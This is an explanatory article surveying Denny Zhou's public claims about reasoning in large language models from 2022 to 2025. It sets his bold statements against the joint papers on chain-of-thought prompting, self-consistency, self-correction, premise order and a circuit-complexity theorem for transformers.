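# Denny Zhou's public claims about reasoning in large language models, 2022 to 2025

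## 2022 to 2023: Written steps let a model learn from a few examples

Denny Zhou is a computer scientist who founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, which is now part of Google DeepMind. As of January 2026, his homepage listed him as Principal Scientist and Research Director there. He works on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and is best known for the finding that these models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

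Zhou gives his own views in talks, slides and posts on X, but the three papers behind his early claims are joint work. He is the last of nine authors on chain-of-thought prompting, the last of eight on self-consistency and the first of eleven on least-to-most prompting. His own statements are best kept apart from the papers because the claims in his slides are much bolder.

### How a language model produces text

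A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "AI is the", an example from Zhou's slides, "future" might get a high probability and "spoon" a tiny one. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining. It repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to improve the predictions. PaLM, the Google model in many of the early experiments, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens.

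To write an answer, the model adds one token, recomputes the probabilities and adds another. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question always yields the same text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs yield different texts. In both cases the probability of a whole text *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ after a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

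$$P(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(t_k \mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Users can also steer a model without training it further. In few-shot prompting, they place a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. OpenAI's researchers popularised the technique with GPT-3 in 2020. It worked for many simple tasks but did poorly on tasks that take several steps.

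### What Zhou thought machine learning lacked

Zhou began with the complaint that a conventional machine learning system needs thousands of labelled examples (inputs that people have paired with the right outputs) to learn a task that a person picks up from two or three. Researchers had spent decades trying to reduce that number. In the abstract for a Harvard talk, on the Kempner Institute's page *Teach Language Models to Reason* (2023), Zhou wrote that none of their methods had proved highly effective on real language tasks. He attributed this to "a fundamental flaw in machine learning", the absence of reasoning. In his view, people can learn from a few examples because they can reason, so they don't have to rely on the statistics of large data sets.

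Zhou (2023) wrote, "We have found a simple way to solve reasoning", in *Teach Language Models to Reason*, the September slides of a talk he gave at several universities. The way was to teach language models as one teaches children. He was more guarded about AI in general. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Google DeepMind Researcher Discusses Emergence of Reasoning in AI at Harvard* (2023) that he told the audience AI still had a long way to go compared with human thinking.

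This argument has a gap, because a language model that learns a task from two examples has already processed hundreds of billions of tokens, far more text than any child meets, so it still depends heavily on data. The experiments can support the narrower but still substantial claim that, after pretraining, written steps sharply cut the number of labelled examples a new task requires.

### The last-letter task

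Zhou wanted a problem that was trivial for people and hard for machines. He settled on joining the last letters of words, so that "Elon Musk" becomes "nk" and "Bill Gates" becomes "ls". In *Large Language Model Reasoning*, a 2025 lecture at Stanford, he recalled that he had started with first letters, but every large model he tried could already join them, which he attributed to the many initials on the web. When he switched to last letters, all of the models failed. The joint paper on chain-of-thought prompting includes a small check of the easier version, in which GPT-3 correctly joined the first letters for nine of ten common names.

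The two tasks have about equally simple rules, so a system that had learned to "take a letter from each word and join them" should manage both. A system that relied on patterns in its training text would manage only the version found in that text, and the models behaved this way. According to Zhou's slides, more examples showing only the input and output did not help.

Adding the intermediate steps to the example's answer did help. For "Elon Musk", the answer now states that the last letter of "Elon" is "n", the last letter of "Musk" is "k", and joining them gives "nk". The model then follows the same steps for "Barack Obama" and gets "ka". Zhou wrote that one such example is enough, as it is for humans.

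Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On two-word names, PaLM 540B got 7.6% right from examples without steps and almost 100% when the examples included them. With the same two-word examples but longer names to process, it got 94.8% right on three words and 63.0% on four, compared with zero on both when the examples had no steps. Wei and colleagues call this a toy task, since the examples supply the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. Small models still failed at it, and the version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters stayed under 20% on two-word names.

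### Chain-of-thought prompting

The general method, chain-of-thought prompting, puts a step-by-step solution between the question and the answer in each example. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first states that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the ordinary prompt, the model wrongly answers 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

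Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of mathematics problems. They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. They did not train the models further, and they used greedy decoding for all answers. The hardest of the five sets was GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. With the examples, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Accuracy improved little or not at all on problems that need a single operation.

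Three control experiments provide evidence about why the steps help. For comparison, LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary prompting and 14.3% with chains of thought.

- When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4%. The problems seem to be too hard to turn into an equation in one go.
- When they showed a row of dots as long as the equation, which gives the model extra tokens but no content, it scored 6.4%.
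- When they put the explanation after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the benefit is not just that an explanation stirs up relevant knowledge.

Both the content of the model's written steps and their placement before the answer appear to matter. A manual check of LaMDA's answers is consistent with this. Among 50 correct answers, nearly all had sound steps. Among 50 wrong ones, 46% of the chains of steps were almost right, with a minor mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings.

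Wei and colleagues also concluded that chains of thought bring gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones write fluent but illogical steps and often do worse than with ordinary prompting. PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1% with chains of thought. But PaLM 62B's rose from 9.6% to 29.9%, so the threshold looks less strict than 100 billion and probably depends on the model family. Zhou was blunter about the role of size in a post on X, where he used parrots as an image for models that mimic human language and answered "Scaling up!" to the question of how to make them intelligent.

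Zhou credited earlier researchers with the idea of written steps. In the slides for *Teach Language Models to Reason* (Zhou, December 2023), he cites Ling and colleagues (who trained a model on worked solutions in 2017), the OpenAI team behind GSM8K, and a 2021 method that has a model write down a program's intermediate results. All of that work involved training. The new finding in 2022 was that a few examples in the prompt were enough. Zhou later argued that the prompt only brings out an ability the model already has from pretraining.

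Zhou told audiences in his slides that his team had found a way to solve reasoning. But in their paper, Wei, Zhou and their colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

### Problems harder than the examples

The drop from two-word to four-word names shows that chain-of-thought prompting generalizes poorly to problems longer than those in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by having the model break a problem into easier subproblems, then solve them in order, with each earlier answer added to the prompt for the next. For a list of twelve words, the model solves the first word, then the first two, and so on, adding one letter each time. With code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, accuracy on twelve-word lists was 74.0%, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting.

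Least-to-most prompting had its most striking result on SCAN, a test in which a system translates commands into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. In the hardest version, the test sequences are longer than any in the training data. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of this version, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. The least-to-most prompt contained 14 examples of translation and 8 of decomposition, whereas earlier specialised systems that solved SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

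The researchers did part of the work on SCAN themselves by choosing translation examples that covered the full meaning of its small command language, and its commands are easy to split into parts. On GSM8K, where the main difficulty is finding the right subproblems, the method raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%, though the gain was larger on problems of five steps or more, from 39.1% to 45.2%. Zhou and colleagues report that the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems once somebody supplied the correct decomposition. They also found that a prompt for decomposing mathematics problems does not carry over to common-sense questions, so each new domain needs its own examples.

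### Self-consistency: adding up the paths to an answer

Self-consistency keeps the prompt unchanged. It samples many solutions to the same question from the model and selects the answer that occurs most often.

Call the question *x*, a written path of steps *r* and the final answer *a*. Greedy decoding looks for the most probable text as a whole, that is, the best pair of path and answer:

$$(\hat r,\hat a)=\arg\max_{r,a}P(r,a\mid x)$$

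It does not always find even that pair, because the best token at each step need not lead to the best complete text. But the user does not care about the path. The user wants the most probable answer, whichever way the model gets there, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all the paths that end in it:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}P(a\mid x)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{r}P(r,a\mid x)$$

The most probable reasoning path does not always end in the most probable answer. For example, a model solving a word problem whose correct answer is 18 might give its most probable path a probability of 0.30, and that path might end in 26. Two other paths, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.20, end in 18, and the remaining 0.25 is spread over other answers. Choosing the most probable path gives 26. Adding the probabilities of paths that share an answer gives 0.45 for 18 and 0.30 for 26, so 18 is the most probable answer.

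Nobody can list every path, but sampling estimates the sum. If the model writes *m* solutions with final answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, the rule is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1(a_i=a)$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 when a sampled answer matches *a* and 0 otherwise. Each path turns up about as often as its probability dictates. In 100 samples of the case above, around 45 would end in 18 and around 30 in 26.

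Statisticians use the term "marginalization" for this summing, and Zhou warned his audiences not to be "superficial" and mistake the method for mere majority voting. The distinction matters when a model answers without steps, because there are then no paths to add up and one can simply read off the most probable answer.

An experiment in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) fits this account. PaLM scored 74.4% on GSM8K when each sampled answer counted once, but only 59.9% when each was weighted by the full probability of its text. One would expect this drop if sampling already favours probable paths, because the weights then count that probability a second time. The match with the theory is not exact, because the team sampled PaLM with settings that shift probability towards likelier tokens. The vote therefore estimates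 the sums for a somewhat sharpened version of the model.

The gains on GSM8K were large. The percentages below are averages over ten runs, with 40 samples per question. The two papers report separate measurements of the chain-of-thought baseline.

| Model | Answer only (Wei and colleagues) | Chain of thought (Wei and colleagues) | Chain of thought (Wang and colleagues) | With self-consistency (Wang and colleagues) |
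|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 78.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |

Later models have saturated GSM8K and similar benchmarks, and Zhou reported that PaLM 2, PaLM's 2023 successor, scored 92% with the same method. In 2022 the important comparison was with OpenAI's approach of finetuning GPT-3 on thousands of human-written solutions, which had reached 55% with the help of a verifier, a second model that judges answers. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that finetuning alone would need at least a hundred times more data to approach 80%. Codex came within two points of 80% with eight worked examples. This comparison is probably the best single piece of evidence for Zhou's claim about labelled data, although the models differed in more than their prompts.

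Most of the improvement came from sampling different reasoning paths, not from repetition alone. Voting over 40 sampled paths raised LaMDA's GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%. When Wang and colleagues instead shuffled the order of the examples 40 times and voted over the model's greedy answers, accuracy rose only to 19.2%.

Mathematically, voting is guaranteed only to find the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore also hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning agree on their answer more often than mistaken ones do. This held across their arithmetic tests, and agreement was a fair guide to accuracy. Zhou later said that when more than 80% of samples agree on a GSM8K answer, it is nearly always right. Voting helps little when a model seldom finds the correct answer. LaMDA scored 8.2% on four-word last-letter problems both with and without self-consistency.

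The method also takes more computation, since 40 samples mean 40 full solutions, though Wang and colleagues found that five or ten give most of the benefit. It needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For summaries and other free text, the December slides describe a variant in which the model reads all its responses and picks the one most consistent with the rest.

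## 2023 to 2024: Three failures in distraction, self-correction and the order of premises

In benchmarks such as GSM8K, nearly every sentence in a problem matters, and the facts tend to come in the order the solver needs them. While Zhou's team was raising scores on such problems, it was also altering them slightly to see when the models failed. Zhou closed a lecture at Berkeley in September 2024 with three limitations: irrelevant text easily distracts language models, they cannot yet correct their own reasoning, and they depend on the order of a problem's premises. Each claim is based on a paper of which Zhou is the last author.

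### Distraction

Zhou's slide on distraction shows a word problem whose answer is 76 dollars. When the problem also contains an irrelevant sentence about rent, the model answers 66.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated 58,052 math problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence. They started from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted the sentence before the question. They varied the sentence's topic, the person it mentions and the size of the number in it. They then tested two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on a sample of 4,000 problems.

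In one problem, the model must work out how much Maria spends on soap in a year if each bar costs 8 dollars and lasts two months. It correctly answers 48 dollars until the researchers add that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model then multiplies 8 by 12 and answers 96. With least-to-most prompting, it assumes that Maria buys soap every ten months and answers 960. The first mistake shows that the extra sentence can cause an error even when the model doesn't use the number in it.

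With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 scored 95.0% on the clean problems and 72.4% on the altered ones. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised the second score to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Self-consistency with 20 samples raised it further, to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 samples was right on 99.7% of the problems, so the model could nearly always find the solution but did not do so consistently. Only code-davinci-002 dropped by more than 20 points. The other model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80.0% to 68.4%.

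Part of the drop is probably due to how the team chose its problems. Code-davinci-002 solved only about 60% of a wider GSM8K sample with the same prompt, so the 95% of selected problems it solved include some it only barely got right, and almost any change might make it fail those. But the content of the added sentence clearly mattered too. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was unrelated to the problem's topic and 63.1% when it was on topic.

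Irrelevant information distracts people too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that newer language models still lost accuracy when coherent but irrelevant context surrounded a question they could otherwise answer, though training aimed at this weakness helped.

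### Self-correction

By 2023 several groups had reported that a language model could improve its answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model with this ability would not give the right answer the first time. They tested self-correction with three prompts in a row:

1. Solve the problem.
2. Review the previous answer and find problems with it.
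3. Improve the answer on the basis of those problems.

A second round repeats the last two steps. At no point does the model receive any outside sign of whether it was right.

In one of their examples, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost 5 dollars. GPT-3.5 has to work out what he spends in 30 days. It calculates that he needs half a pack of 4 a day, which costs 2.50 dollars, and correctly answers 75. When the researchers ask for a review, the model writes that it made a mistake. It calculates that a pack lasts two days, so 30 days require 15 packs, but then multiplies 15 by the daily cost of 2.50 instead of the pack price of 5. Its revised answer is 37.50, which it keeps in the last step.

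The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K. For the last column, the researchers tested two of the models and used the known answer to decide when to stop.

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Up to two rounds, stopping at the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
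| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The losses were sometimes larger on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where one round of self-correction cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The test's wrong options often look relevant, so a model reconsidering its first choice can easily switch to another. Some of the smaller differences mean little because all models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 GSM8K questions. GPT-4-Turbo's net loss of 1.5 points, for example, amounts to three questions.

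Asking a model to "find problems" could imply that there are some, so the team tried neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K when asked to verify its answer and explain. The wording therefore accounts for some of the drop in scores, but none of the three prompts they tried raised scores on either test.

### Why the earlier gains vanished

A review can turn wrong answers into right ones, and it can also do the reverse. If *A*₁ is the accuracy of the first answers, *g* the share of all questions on which the model goes from wrong to right, and *l* the share on which it goes from right to wrong, then accuracy after the review is

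$$A_2=A_1+g-l$$

Some of the earlier studies had compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the process as soon as the two matched, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This sets *l* to zero, and accuracy can only rise. With this rule, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, and random guessing among the remaining ones, with two further tries, would have brought it to about 88%. In real use the solution is unknown, and the model must judge which answers to leave alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models lack this judgement.

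They trace another reported gain to an incomplete first prompt. An earlier study had asked a model to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the prompt for the later review made clear that it had to include all of them. In a rerun of that study's prompts, review raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the team put the requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words on its first try, and review then lowered the share to 75.1%.

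Debate between copies of a model improved accuracy, but less than self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent samples. In the debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. One round took six responses in all and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.2%, while self-consistency reached 85.3% with six responses. A second round brought the total to nine responses and scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for self-consistency with nine. Huang and colleagues regard debate as another way of reaching agreement among samples, in which the models decide the answer instead of a vote count. Debate probably scored lower because copies that have read each other's answers are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

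### External feedback

Zhou concluded that models need external feedback to correct their reasoning. Programming is the clearest case, because a computer can run a program and report what went wrong. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues had the model write a program, explain it line by line, and revise it using the results of running it. Zhou is again the last author.

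In one of their examples, the model has to query a database for customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" among their order statuses. Its first query finds customers with either status. Its revised query requires a single order to have both at once, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. From this result, the model infers that the two conditions contradict each other. It then looks up the two groups of customers separately and keeps those who appear in both.

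Unit tests, which check a program's output on sample inputs, brought the largest gains. When translating programs from C++ to Python, Codex improved from 80.4% to 92.5% and GPT-4 from 77.3% to 90.4%. These figures have the same weakness as the studies that Huang and colleagues criticized, because the tests used to decide when the model should stop were also used to grade the result. But programmers often have such tests, and GPT-4 still improved under a stricter design. On a set of short Python tasks, it rose from 72.8% to 80.6% when it saw one test while two others remained hidden for grading.

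The same experiments also count somewhat against Zhou's lesson. When the researchers did not run the code and the model had only its own explanations, GPT-4 still improved from 72.8% to 76.4% on the Python tasks, and Codex from 61.4% to 66.2%. On translation, Codex gained 3.5 points, GPT-4 about one point and GPT-3.5 none. Self-correction without feedback was therefore weak and unreliable in 2023, but it sometimes helped with code.

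### Training models to correct themselves

Researchers still disagreed about whether prompting alone could produce self-correction, as the title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) shows. Three months later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* and found no major work in which prompting had succeeded. They set out to train the skill instead. The team worked at Google DeepMind, as Zhou did, but he was not involved.

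The team first tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Without special training, its accuracy was 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it corrected 4.6% of all answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong. The team then tried supervised finetuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones, but the second attempt was only 1.8 points more accurate than the first. When they added examples in which both attempts were right, the model stopped changing its answers and gained nothing. The mistakes collected in advance also did not represent well the mistakes that the finetuned model later made.

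Reinforcement learning worked better because the model practised on its own errors. It wrote two attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded them by checking them against the known answer. The first stage trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the model's original behaviour, so that the model didn't just learn to write a better first attempt and leave it unchanged. The second stage trained both attempts, with a bonus when the second improved on the first. After training, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first, without an answer checker. The paper reports a gain of 15.6 points because, before training, the second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than the first.

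This contradicts Zhou's claim if he meant that language models cannot correct themselves without feedback at the time of answering. It does not contradict what Huang and colleagues found, because they only prompted models that had not been trained to self-correct, and the "Yet" at the end of their title allows for later progress. A defender of Zhou could fairly say that the skill came from external feedback, which the answer checker had supplied in advance. But this defence makes the claim much weaker, because verdicts on old problems don't show whether the model's answer to a new one is right. The model seems to have learned something general about recognising its mistakes.

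Reasoning models, which are also trained with feedback, can correct themselves without outside help while answering. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in the same month as Zhou's lecture. Developers train these models to write long solutions before the final answer, and the models often recheck a step partway through and redo it without being prompted to. It is harder to measure how much this correction contributes, because the models also reason at greater length before any revision. Kumar and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring both attempts, but a reasoning model's final score combines them. In July 2025, *Self-Correction Bench* still described a "self-correction blind spot" in language models, along with ways to address it.

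### The order of premises

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested Zhou's third limitation in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* by reordering the facts in a problem without changing its answer. In one example, Thomas withdraws 1,000 dollars in 20-dollar bills, which makes 50 bills. He loses 10 on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his remaining money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills, ending up with 240. The reordered version mentions the loss last, although its wording still places it on the way home, before the spending. All four models in the study, GPT-4-turbo, PaLM 2-L, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo, solved the original but got the reordered version wrong. The response shown in the paper follows the order of the sentences and subtracts the 10 bills at the end, which gives 290.

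The team rewrote 220 GSM8K problems in this way. It also generated logic puzzles with rules made of invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked whether a fact about Alice follows. Each puzzle needs 4 to 12 rules, and the model has to give a fully valid proof. The puzzle figures below are for 12 rules, first in the order the proof uses them and then in an order unrelated to the proof. All figures are percentages.

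| Model | Word problems, original | Word problems, reordered | Puzzles, proof order | Puzzles, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 | 30.0 | 0.5 |

On word problems, the drop is about 10 points on average. The researchers found the new orders by having a program try one after another until a model failed, and they used the failing order if it preserved the answer. The figures therefore describe unfavourable orders, and a random reordering would probably cause a smaller drop.

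Zhou's slide gave a drop of more than 30 points on the puzzles for all the models, which overstates the paper's results. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo could lose more than 40 points on puzzles with fewer rules, and PaLM 2-L lost 30 when the order was exactly reversed. GPT-4-turbo lost between 12 and 20, depending on the order. It lost more than 30 only when the puzzles also contained rules that the proof did not need, in one case dropping from 80.5% to 49.5%.

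Judging from the errors, order matters because models tend to apply the rules in the sequence in which they read them. When the next rule does not apply yet, they often invent the missing fact. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may come from generating text from left to right or from habits in the training data, but they leave the explanation open. They also argue that people are much less sensitive to order. The evidence for this is thin, because the psychological study they discuss most closely varied whether rules or facts came first, and they did not test people on their own puzzles.

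### Brittleness in the models of 2026

All three papers tested models that are now several generations old. The best recent evidence on whether small changes still make models fail comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test with 544 prompts that people find easy. The prompts come in families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The exam tests the same general weakness as the earlier experiments with irrelevant sentences and shuffled premises, but doesn't repeat them.

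The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Occasional random errors could explain most of this drop, without any special sensitivity to rewording, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Shi and colleagues used a similar but much stricter measure in 2023, with about 40 versions of each problem instead of four. On that measure, code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting solved every version of just 6% of the problems.

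Trick questions in text have become easier for models too. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions. Its makers used to write that people outperformed every model they had tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since removed that claim. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the remaining wrong answers involve visual perception, where extra reasoning helps far less than it does with text and symbols.

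## 2024: Why written steps add power, and why pretrained models can already reason

By 2024 Zhou's team had measured how much written steps help but had no good explanation for why. Zhou then co-wrote a proof that intermediate tokens let a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, solve problems it otherwise cannot. In a separate paper from the same month, he and Xuezhi Wang reported that pretrained models can write such steps without a prompt that asks for them, if decoding looks beyond the most probable first token.

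### Serial and parallel computation

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and can use only the results of the layers below it. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many computations can build on one another before the model produces its next token. A longer question adds more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers.

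A simple case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 1011, a running value that starts at 0 and flips at every 1 goes 1, 1, 0, 1 from left to right. The last value is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. If the model writes these values down, it needs only one small computation per token, because each written value re-enters at the first layer as part of the input. If it has to answer at once, it must fit the whole chain, or some parallel shortcut, into its layers, which is easy for four digits but not for arbitrarily long strings. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) compares this to adding 20-digit numbers, which people do column by column on paper.

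### The circuit theorem

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made the idea precise with Boolean circuits. These are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a circuit's size is its number of gates. Zhou is the third of the four authors. For inputs of length *n* and any polynomial *T*(*n*), they proved that

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)]\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}[T(n),\log n,1]$$

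The left side is the set of problems that circuits with on the order of *T*(*n*) gates can solve. The right side is the set that transformers can solve with fixed depth and precision, a width on the order of log *n*, and on the order of *T*(*n*) intermediate tokens. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and precision is how many bits it uses to store each number.

The proof has the transformer imitate the circuit one gate at a time:

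1. Number the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it.
2. Store the wiring in the position encodings, the numbers that tell the model where in the text it is. Each position holds the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs.
3. At each step, the attention part of the network fetches the input values, and the feedforward part applies the gate.
4. The model writes the result as its next token, and later gates can read it.

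Updating a running value takes four gates, because "exactly one of *a* and *b*" means (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*). For 1011, this construction writes 12 bits, and every fourth bit is a running value.

The table compares this result with the limits that Li and colleagues proved for short chains. In every row, the depth stays fixed as the input grows.

| Intermediate tokens | Precision | Width | What the transformer can solve |
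|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to order log *n* | Fixed | Polynomial in *n* | At most AC⁰, the problems for circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size |
| None, or up to order log *n* | Order log *n* bits, without exponents | Polynomial in *n* | At most TC⁰, which also allows gates that take a majority vote |
| Order *T*(*n*) | Fixed | Order log *n* | Everything that circuits of size *T*(*n*) solve |

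Parity lies outside AC⁰, so written steps certainly add power under fixed precision. Under the higher precision in the second row, whether they add power depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept, that some problems with small circuits don't have shallow ones.

A chain of log *n* tokens adds nothing beyond these classes because there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions. It showed that a logarithmic chain adds little power, while a chain that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

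Fixed precision is a realistic assumption. Li and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens but uses a 16-bit number format that cannot represent 257. The model therefore cannot take a plain average over 257 tokens.

### The experiments

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, varying the depth and keeping the width at 512. They compared three kinds of training. The first gave the model only the final answer. The second had it write the steps before the answer. The third, called "hint", used the same steps as training targets but didn't feed them back into the model. The hints control for the extra information that written steps give a model to learn from. If that information explained the whole benefit, hints should have worked as well as written steps.

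In one task, the model had to combine a series of reorderings of five items. Without written steps, its accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, and only models that wrote steps solved the task well. On repeated squaring, where each result is squared again and reduced to a remainder, a single layer was enough with written steps. Models that wrote steps also did clearly better at evaluating a random circuit. The fourth task, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, is easy to do in parallel, and shallow models managed it with hints alone until the sequences became long.

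However, the researchers designed every chain of steps by hand and trained the models on these chains. They scored the written-steps models on predicting each token of a correct chain, not on generating the whole chain. The experiments therefore show that small transformers can learn a step-by-step method when someone supplies the steps.

### "Any problem"

In September 2024 Zhou announced the result on X, writing "We have mathematically proven that transformers can solve any problem", as long as they can generate as many intermediate tokens as they need. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, candiddevmike quoted the post and objected that the same could be said of humans, given enough years or generations. Another user replied that being able to represent any algorithm does not help a model with the hard part, finding the right one. A third, who had written earlier work on the subject,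 criticized the paper for claiming a tighter limit on transformers without written steps, arguing that fixed precision is simply a different assumption.

The objection about finding the algorithm is the most serious. In the proof, Li and colleagues put the circuit into the position encodings, so somebody must already know how to solve the problem. They also allow a different transformer for each input length. The proof doesn't imply that training on text, or on anything else, would produce these settings. *Chain-of-thought*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, cites a 1988 result by Rivest and Sloan on how hard it can be to learn a circuit. A learner can feasibly learn circuits of polynomial size from examples that label every step, but learning them from final answers alone is as hard as breaking public-key encryption.

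The post and the theorem also differ on how long the chain can be. The theorem covers chains of polynomial length, and most problems can't be solved by circuits that small. A typical yes-or-no function of 100 bits needs on the order of 10²⁸ gates, so "as many tokens as needed" can be more than anyone could ever generate. At Stanford in April 2025, Zhou said more cautiously that a long enough chain can solve "nearly every computable problem".

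His slides for that lecture, *LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2025), state the theorem for circuits of size *T* and are much closer to the paper than the post is. But they attribute the result to "constant-size transformers", when only the depth is constant. The width grows with the logarithm of the input length, and the table of position encodings grows with every extra token because it stores the circuit's wiring. The slides also state that a model answering directly needs a huge depth or cannot solve the problem at all. This is true of inherently serial problems, but many others, such as adding remainders, are easy to solve in parallel.

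### Reasoning as intermediate tokens

Zhou opened the Stanford lecture by asking whether language models can reason, and said he didn't know because the answer depends on the definition. He uses "reasoning" to mean the intermediate tokens between the input and the output. He said he "never joined" the debates over whether models "really" reason.

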